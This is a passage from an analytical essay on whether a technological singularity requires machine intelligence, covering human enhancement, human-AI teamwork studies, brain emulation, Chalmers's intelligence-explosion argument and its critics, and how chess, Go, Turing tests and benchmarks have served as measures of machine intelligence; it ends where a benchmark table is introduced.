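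*New Paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that this might be the only form of amplification, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to change how AI development turns out. The method removes the weakest part of the biological route, the small gain per round. But the people it produces still have to grow up, so a child conceived this way in 2035 would start research around 2060, which would be late if machines can do research by then.

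A reader in the discussion under *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument, replacing "machine" with "person" and machine design with "improvement of people". The logic still holds, but other readers replied that the gaps remain. They argued that a person with a superhuman IQ still couldn't become expert in every field at once, and that a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps would be no nearer to building a computer. Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* defends a version in which people edit their own genes in a feedback loop. Editing adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence in a brain that has already developed. Pearce's "biohackers" also rely on narrow AI to find the edits, so even this route uses machines, though not an independent artificial mind.

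### Links between brains and computers

Brain-computer interfaces do not require waiting a generation, because engineers can improve a device within years and fit it to an adult. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients a great deal. For something closer to a merger of person and computer, he considered connecting to the optic nerve, which might carry about a million bits per second. That would require detailed knowledge of how the brain handles vision and an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel to those the brain already has would be harder still. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain formed, which would again mean waiting for a child to grow up, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

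The implants tested in people so far fall well short of his lower figure. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient, who is paralysed, moved a cursor at 8 bits per second. Its own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded attempted speech from a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. That speed is roughly 6 bits per second, because a word of English prose carries only a few bits when the preceding words are known. Paradromics, another implant company, announced more than 200 bits per second in 2025, but in sheep. Its software identified sounds from activity in the animals' hearing centres. This measures what the hardware can pick up and doesn't show that a person could deliberately send that much.

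*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. If that is right, a faster connection between brain and computer would not make people think faster. Bostrom had reached a similar view of implants. *SRG 4* lists his reasons: surgery is risky, eyes and fingers are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also thought it infeasible to download knowledge from one brain into another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

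Brain implants can restore a paralysed patient's ability to write or speak, but so far they offer no benefit to a healthy engineer. A loop in which users design better interfaces would require implants that make them better engineers than a screen and keyboard do, and nothing in the published data rates suggests that current implants do this.

### People and machines as a team

A computer can also assist a person from outside the head. Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, to see whether a player could use a strong program "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried this in León, Spain, in 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside them, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines had removed most of his advantage.

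Better evidence for human-machine teams came in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed their win to their skill in managing the machines, and many writers took the result as a model for the future of work. But the programs kept improving, and in 2017 a program playing without human help won a similar tournament. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so whatever a person may still add seldom changes the result.

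Chess could be a special case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many tasks. It gathers 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares the effects using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

The teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the team 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and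 the team 90 percent.

The pattern makes sense if we count the corrections. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person overrules it in 12. The team beats the AI only if the AI was wrong in at least seven of those 12. If a better AI makes only five errors and the person still overrules it 12 times, the team must do worse than the AI alone, because at least seven of the changes will be wrong. So as the AI improves, people have to get better at judging when to overrule it, even though its remaining errors are likely to be harder to see.

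Creative tasks looked more promising in the meta-analysis, with a gain of 0.19 over the better partner alone. But that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks. Most of the experiments also gave people a single recommendation from an older kind of AI, whereas a user can question a chatbot and have it revise its work.

Newer experiments with chatbots have not overturned the result. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave fifty doctors difficult cases. The doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what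 was wrong in written medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without them. This was partly because the users left out information the chatbots needed.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. One person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it. The AI never worked alone in that experiment, so we can't tell whether a person with AI did better than AI alone would have. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all three studies, and by the reasoning of the 2024 meta-analysis, this should make it harder for a person to improve on the AI's result.

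Teams of humans and AI improve quickly because new models can arrive within months, but almost all of the improvement comes from the AI. If such a team became superhuman and kept improving, its later gains would come from better AI, and the people would matter less with each round of improvement unless they kept finding things the AI could not do.

### Humanity as the thing to beat

Prescott (2013), in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, argues that AI should be compared with the collective intelligence of all people and their tools, from the abacus to the internet, rather than with the usual benchmark of an average person's unaided brain, which has changed little in 100,000 years. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calls this collective intelligence a "Global Brain". Prescott thinks its growth is already a runaway process, because science and culture produce more people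 who live longer and learn more. He sees AI as its latest tool, so he counts any advance in AI as an advance for humanity too.

Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, gives evidence for the importance of the collective. Ice trapped two British ships near King William Island in the Arctic in 1846, and every member of the well-equipped expedition died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. No individual could have invented the clothing, snow houses and hunting methods needed to live there; generations had added to them bit by bit. Levy also cites an experiment in which an adult used a rake the wrong way round to pull in sweets. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while children copied the adult. Copying lets people inherit techniques they could never work out for themselves, even though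 it looks less intelligent.

After the ice age, rising seas cut off some populations, and the smaller ones ended up with simpler technology, which fits this account. Prescott's yardstick is also sound for judging the pace of progress. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. A single machine somewhat cleverer than the best of them would add about as much as one more researcher. To outdo all the others together, it would need very many copies or a much larger lead.

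Prescott's conclusion is harder to accept, because it is partly true by definition. If the collective includes AI, then AI can never surpass it. In chess, humanity together with its programs plays at least as well as the programs alone, but this would be true even if no human contributed to a move. A useful test would remove the people and measure how much worse the collective performed. In 2013, Prescott predicted a large loss, because many human skills would be hard to build into machines and there would be little economic reason to try. The experiments on mixed teams count against that forecast for the tasks they cover.

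Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, said the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, however good their connections, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". Suppose people contribute a constant 100 units of intellectual work a year, while machines start at 1 unit and double their contribution every year. After ten years, the machines contribute 1,024 units, and people contribute less than a tenth of the total. The collective's output has grown elevenfold, almost entirely because of the machines.

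Levy's argument has a similar weakness, which he mostly concedes. AI systems could take in human culture from digitised books and journals, and then develop a culture of their own. He hopes they would still value people, because groups reason better when their members think differently. But he accepts that machines might simulate that diversity more efficiently, and he does not claim that his argument is decisive.

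Groups can also improve without AI. *SRG 4* credits writing, printing, money and better-run organisations with making past societies collectively smarter, and Bostrom thought better incentives and less bureaucratic failure could make groups smarter still. Such changes speed up later ones, as printing sped up science, but they spread over decades or centuries, and some can happen only once. About six billion people were online in 2025, so connecting everyone else would enlarge the network by little more than a third. After that, it could grow only by adding machines or as fast as the population, whose growth has slowed.

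### Uploaded brains

Another route on Bostrom's list that starts with people is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, working out from the scan how its cells affect each other, and simulating them on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the steps. The approach is attractive because people could copy an intelligent brain without understanding how intelligence works.

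Copying a human brain is a long way off. In 2024 an international consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how strongly one cell affects another.

A successful emulation would at first be no cleverer than the person scanned, but it could run faster and in many places at once. At a hundred times human speed, a team of emulated engineers would do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, though physical experiments would still take their usual time. Copying a trained engineer would take only as long as copying a file, because the copy would not have to grow up. Vinge called this kind of speedup weak superhumanity. It is enough for repeated self-improvement, since engineers who improved the emulation software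 or the chips would work faster in the next round, without the 25-year wait for a new generation that biology requires.

For the test of whether a singularity needs machines, an uploaded human mind counts as machine intelligence. It would be an independent mind running on a computer, and the computer would provide its speed and its ability to be copied, the two things that could cause runaway progress. The mind itself would have been designed by evolution and first lived as a person, so a singularity by this route would not need anyone to build an artificial mind from scratch.

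## Whether the machine must truly think

Philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded engineer would understand engineering or only produce the same designs as someone who did. The same question arises for programs that people write from scratch. The answer matters for a singularity only if the feedback loop needs understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a form meant to hold whether or not the machines understand what they are doing.

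### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in an essay on the site of the think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The paper does define them. Its argument has three premises:

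1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. The definition is narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if a defeater could be anything that prevents a singularity.

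Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that the simulation would behave as the brain does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom objected that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live where it did, however rarely that happens, so our existence is poor evidence that it was easy. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on brain emulation.

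The second premise depends on how AI is produced. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. A learning algorithm looks more promising, because its designers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expects emulation to help people find such a method even if it can't produce AI+ by itself.

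The third premise contains Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the ratio of its intelligence to its creator's. If each machine can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the sequence eventually passes any fixed level. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence is defined as a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

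His defence of the thesis is fairly thin. He points out that small differences in people's design ability can lead to very large differences in what they design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of importance. But that compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis requires a cleverer designer to keep making equal gains as the problems change. The example doesn't show whether the problems get harder.

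A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied Good's wording to teaching, which showed how little it proves without the proportionality thesis. If a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher, then a superteacher could train still better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but Good's argument needs the proportionality thesis to establish that difference.

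Chalmers sorts what could prevent an explosion into three kinds of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles** would make the loop itself fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next.
- **Correlation obstacles** would leave the loop running without much effect on anything else. Machines might become ever better at programming and no better at science or politics.
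- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters. Disasters and shortages of energy or money could stop the process, and so could a decision by people or machines not to continue.

He thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity. Human population likewise stopped following von Foerster's curve because people wanted fewer children.

### What the Chinese room leaves standing

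John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that a program can't think. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the symbols against the rules and passes out answers. The answers would convince a native speaker that he knows Chinese, but he understands neither them nor the questions. A computer also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

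*Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. It does not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. The Chinese room thought experiment grants that the answers are perfect. Suppose the slips of paper carry specifications for a computer chip, and the man passes out a better design than any engineer could produce. A factory can build the chip whether or not anyone in the room understood it, and the new chip can run the next rulebook faster.

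For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers separates performance from understanding and measures intelligence only by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce. He then concludes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will exist, and that they would transform the world even if nothing in them was conscious. Searle's objection doesn't challenge any premise of this version, and neither does a related one by the philosopher Ned Block, who also argued that a system could behave like a person and still lack intelligence.

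Chalmers also says that someone who equates intelligence with understanding can still accept the argument, because an emulated brain would understand as much as the original. Searle denies this, so the argument avoids his objection only when it defines intelligence by behaviour.

If Searle is right, an upload would not be a continuation of the person scanned, and a civilisation made up only of programs might contain nobody who could enjoy or suffer anything. Searle also argued, in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are no real danger. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes his reason, which is that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he meant that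 people need not fear computers "intentionally" setting out to destroy them. But a computer that can't intend anything may still do the damage, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without any desire, in Searle's sense, to win.

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computation can reproduce everything human thought does. He relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such a statement is true, so their thinking can't consist in following any such set of rules. The usual reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that rules as complicated as those of their own thinking are consistent.

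If Penrose is nevertheless right, ordinary computers would never match people at everything, and the first premise would fail for them. Chalmers replies that the premise doesn't require an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that it is a physical mechanism, so people might build a device that uses the same processes. Penrose's argument also doesn't show that designing better machines needs the kind of insight he says computers lack. A system could miss some mathematical truths that people see and still design better chips than they do.

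Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a similar objection to the later steps, arguing that ordinary computers could never create a system of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that this is no reason to think superintelligence needs a higher class. If people are themselves ordinary computing systems, then everything from a mouse to Einstein belongs to one class, which may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein. A computer that could direct physical processes might also be able to have a machine unlike itself built.

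Two other objections deny that machines could perform as well as humans. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that minds don't work by following symbolic rules, but he allowed that they might work like networks of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are networks of that kind, so his objection mostly applies to an older method. A strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, could rule out human-level AI. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the question settled.

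### One general machine or many narrow ones

A machine can be general without understanding anything, as the man in Searle's Chinese room would be if his rulebook covered every subject. A machine could also be excellent at one job and useless at the rest. Chalmers's argument allows for both, because he restates it without using "intelligence". He needs some capacity G, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build systems with more G than they have, and systems with more G must be proportionately better at building systems with still more. If both conditions hold, G explodes. Any other capacity H, such as scientific reasoning, explodes too if large enough gains in G always bring gains in H.

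In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes what such a loop might look like without a general machine. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so advances in AI will speed up the research that produces further advances.

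In this picture, separate services suggest designs, write code, run tests, monitor finished systems and upgrade them. No service has to rewrite itself or pursue a plan of its own. The research system improves as a whole, much as better machine tools help to make better machine tools. Drexler's example of a service is translation, which could draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry but still finish its job once the text is translated. People could choose the goals and watch the results without taking part in the fastest steps.

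Drexler calls the end state comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he writes that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI. Generality therefore remains, but as a property of the whole collection of services, which includes one for developing new services. A loop confined to AI research could start with far fewer services, since it needs only those that AI research uses. But Drexler assumes that every research task can be automated, and the loop would still have to wait for people to do any that can't.

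In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that a collection of narrow services could compete with a unified system for long, because many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so developers might save effort by building those abilities once. Systems trained as a whole were also already outperforming those built from separately designed parts.

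Ngo also expected agency to re-emerge. Something has to choose and combine the services for a new task, and a service that did this well would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead. If a chief executive could no longer improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carried it out, the company would have little reason to keep the executive. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

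Four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, but a single large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex to be worthwhile, and he now thought someone would probably build them. He thought his account of research had held up better, because developers were using language models to produce training data for other language models, without any model having to modify itself.

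Ngo was closer to the truth about how AI would be built, since AI companies now use general models for parts of their own research. But Drexler's point about what the loop requires still stands, because neither the success of general models nor Ngo's objections show that a collection of narrow tools couldn't do the same research. General models may just be the cheapest way to get the necessary skills at once.

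### From smarter to much smarter

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects machines to surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted this would happen within 30 or 40 years but doubted that machines would then rapidly improve themselves without limit. One of his main arguments is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people had improved.

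This objection is sound against anyone who infers a feedback loop from better performance at ordinary tasks, but it is weaker against a system whose task is AI research. Drexler records that only a year later, researchers used machine learning to find better training rules and components for neural networks. This automated part of the work, but people still did the more creative part, which was defining the range of designs to search.

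Walsh uses diminishing returns to challenge the proportionality thesis itself. If each improvement is half the size of the last, he writes, a system can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. That limit assumes that the first improvement adds 50 percent. Chalmers's own example of shrinking gains, 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, levels off at about 21 percent above the starting point.

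Intelligence can grow without limit and still grow too slowly to matter. Suppose the first generation gains 10 percent, the second gains half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on. Intelligence then has no ceiling, but reaching a hundred times the starting level takes about 60 billion billion generations. A defence of the thesis therefore has to show how fast the gains shrink, if they do.

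Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, also objected that ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because they require each generation to beat the last by at least δ. That answers the logical objection, but it leaves open whether machines that meet the definition will keep appearing. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it. Philosophy is unlikely to settle the thesis, because it depends on the returns to research, which economists try to estimate from data.

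Walsh adds that the problems may become harder faster than the machines improve. In some computing problems, for example, each extra item doubles the work. A computer that is twice as fast can then handle only one more item in the same time, so exponential growth in speed produces only linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. Walsh acknowledges that approximate methods are often good enough for AI systems, though these have limits too.

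*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) is also about speed. In the simplest argument for an explosion, computers double in speed every two years of research. Once machines of human ability do the research, each doubling halves the time to the next, so growth becomes hyperbolic and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but Hutter asks whether anyone would be more intelligent even before then.

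Hutter imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes cleverer. If it speeds up only the minds, they have longer to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they also wait longer for new information. People outside would at first see faster and perhaps cleverer activity. Later they could no longer follow it, and the society's records might look like random noise to them, as perfectly compressed data does. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that possibly nobody would observe one.

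That conclusion seems too strong when applied to outsiders who receive the results. They may not be able to follow the reasoning behind a new drug, but they can check whether it works. Chalmers makes a similar point about visible effects and adds that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. A system that did in one second what took hundreds of brilliant scientists five years on the Manhattan Project would be far more capable than any person, even if its individual thoughts were no deeper.

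Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in noughts and crosses, because nobody can improve on a player who never makes a mistake. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though computing it is far from practical. For the world in general, Hutter uses a measure he developed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's success at reaching goals over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Scores run from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score, but no real computer could run it, so real systems could only approach that score.

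A maximum score doesn't rule out large effects, because a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest. Whether there is a maximum also depends on the scale. As a chess program's score approaches 1, the transformed score 1/(1 − score) rises to infinity, although the program plays the same moves. Walsh sees no reason why the limit must be far above human intelligence, while Chalmers and Hutter think it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to it. Their view is more plausible, given how recently human intelligence evolved, but a distant limit is no evidence that progress towards it would be fast.

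### Which singularity needs which machine

The accelerating progress Ulam described doesn't require machines to think. Machines could bring it about by doing the work of inventors, as long as they covered enough of the research that people didn't slow them down. A collection of services could provide that breadth as well as a single machine could.

Good's loop requires only that machines be skilled at designing machines and that the gains not shrink too quickly, so a system that understood nothing could start an intelligence explosion.

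Vinge's singularity also requires superhuman minds to take over driving progress, so skill at machine design must carry over to science and most other work, or at least to building systems that excel at them. Speed and copying would be enough for weak superhumanity, but strong superhumanity requires minds that are better in some way other than speed. Hutter's argument applies directly to anyone who cites faster computers as evidence of such minds. If Searle is right, no program could literally be a superhuman mind, though programs could still bring about every change that Vinge predicted.

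Consciousness matters most in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with machines. Chalmers believes that a computer with the same internal organisation as a brain would have the same kind of mind. If Searle is right instead, people who replaced more and more of their brains with programs would gradually stop understanding anything, while everyone around them saw them become more capable.

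## How tests of machine intelligence have been replaced

A forecast that machines will reach human-level intelligence by some year depends on how that intelligence is tested, and people have often changed the test before the year arrived. In 1957 the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997, and by then few people thought this showed that machines could think. Simon's date was clearly wrong by thirty years, but if he had predicted "a thinking machine" and left chess as the unstated test, his supporters and critics could both have claimed to be right in 1997.

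When people raise the standard for machine intelligence, a forecast that came true in its original sense looks false. A forecast can also come true because somebody chose an easier test.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described it in *Machines Who Think* (first published in 1979). Whenever a program managed something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. She also noticed that other fields absorbed AI's practical successes, which left AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

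The best-known wording comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom Douglas Hofstadter quoted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected the quotation in *CV*, a web page about his career. What he had said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

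The difference between the two wordings matters for forecasts. Hofstadter's version concerns the label on a field of research, and a machine that reads cheques works just as well after people stop calling it AI. Tesler's version concerns intelligence itself and, taken literally, makes an intelligent machine impossible by definition, because a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Under that definition, a forecast of an intelligent machine could never come true.

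*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) draws attention to a report in which Alan Turing discussed intelligence as an "emotional concept". He expected people to feel little temptation to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour they could explain and predict, so an expert might deny it where a layperson saw it. He also knew that people can make the opposite error and imagine a mind behind very simple rules, which is now called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot.

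### Chess and Go

The mathematician Claude Shannon predicted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a strong chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Simon and two colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with the game and prefer to talk about poetry.

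IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that engineers and chess masters had tuned, and it could only play chess. A year earlier, after the machine won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Most people likewise took the second of Shannon's options and narrowed their idea of thinking to exclude chess.

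Replacing the test was reasonable, because a pass is evidence of intelligence only if an unintelligent machine would probably fail. Suppose an intelligent machine has a 90 percent chance of beating a game's champion and an unintelligent one has a 1 percent chance. A win then multiplies the odds that the machine is intelligent by 90. Once engineers have shown that fast search is enough to win, the unintelligent machine's chance also rises to about 90 percent, and a win is no longer much evidence of intelligence.

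Go became the next test. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so the search methods that won at chess couldn't look far enough ahead. Strong players said they relied on intuition. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. It had learned to judge which moves looked promising and which side was ahead by studying human games and playing against itself, and it searched only the promising lines of play. AlphaGo had therefore acquired something like the intuition that people thought Go required, but only for Go.

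*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's point that some games people find easy are much harder for AI than Go. It also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that seeing and moving feel effortless only because evolution has refined them for so long. Simon, Hut and many others chose tests that clever people find difficult, but how hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

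Even within Go, a program strong enough to beat champions can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a later Go program of superhuman strength, and found that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent slowly encircled one of its groups. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, exploited this weakness to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Champions had never exposed it because they don't normally play that way.

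### The imitation game

Turing proposed a broader test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which claim to be the human, and must pick the person. The conversation can cover almost any subject, so Turing expected the machine to need a wide range of abilities. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reports that Shannon and John McCarthy called it a "strong criterion" in 1956, but that their colleague Marvin Minsky described it in 2013 as "a joke, sort of".

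Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. People later treated this as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because a third of the judges took it for human. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to overlook its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

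Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run more careful versions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each interrogator talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. The best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games and real people did so in 66 percent, so Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 fell short. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which had better controls, GPT-4 scored 54 percent and people 67 percent. Jones and Bergen called this a pass because interrogators did no better on GPT-4 than by guessing. The gap between GPT-4 and people had narrowed only from about 16 points to 13, so the verdict changed mostly because they compared GPT-4's score with chance instead of with people's score.

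Their third experiment, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), avoids the problem by using Turing's original arrangement. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and must decide which is the person, so the machine is always compared directly with a human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

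| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, did better than the people it competed against in both groups. LLaMA, from Meta, did about as well as they did. By Turing's figure of 70 percent, both models would have passed overall even without the persona. But ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns its partner's statements into questions, came within three points of that threshold with the online participants, which suggests the threshold is too low to show much.

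The bottom two rows are the best evidence about what the test measures. GPT-4o can write software and answer examination questions, yet it did no better than ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a machine had to withhold some answers it could have given.

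The experiment supports Jones and Bergen's conclusion that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and measures intelligence only indirectly. They are less convincing when they argue that superficial tricks of style can't explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. If interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with a typical style can beat a person with an unusual one.

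### Benchmarks with an answer key

Most AI researchers now rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, because software can mark every answer the same way. Five benchmarks have served as evidence that AI is approaching human-level ability. The table compares early and later scores on each.

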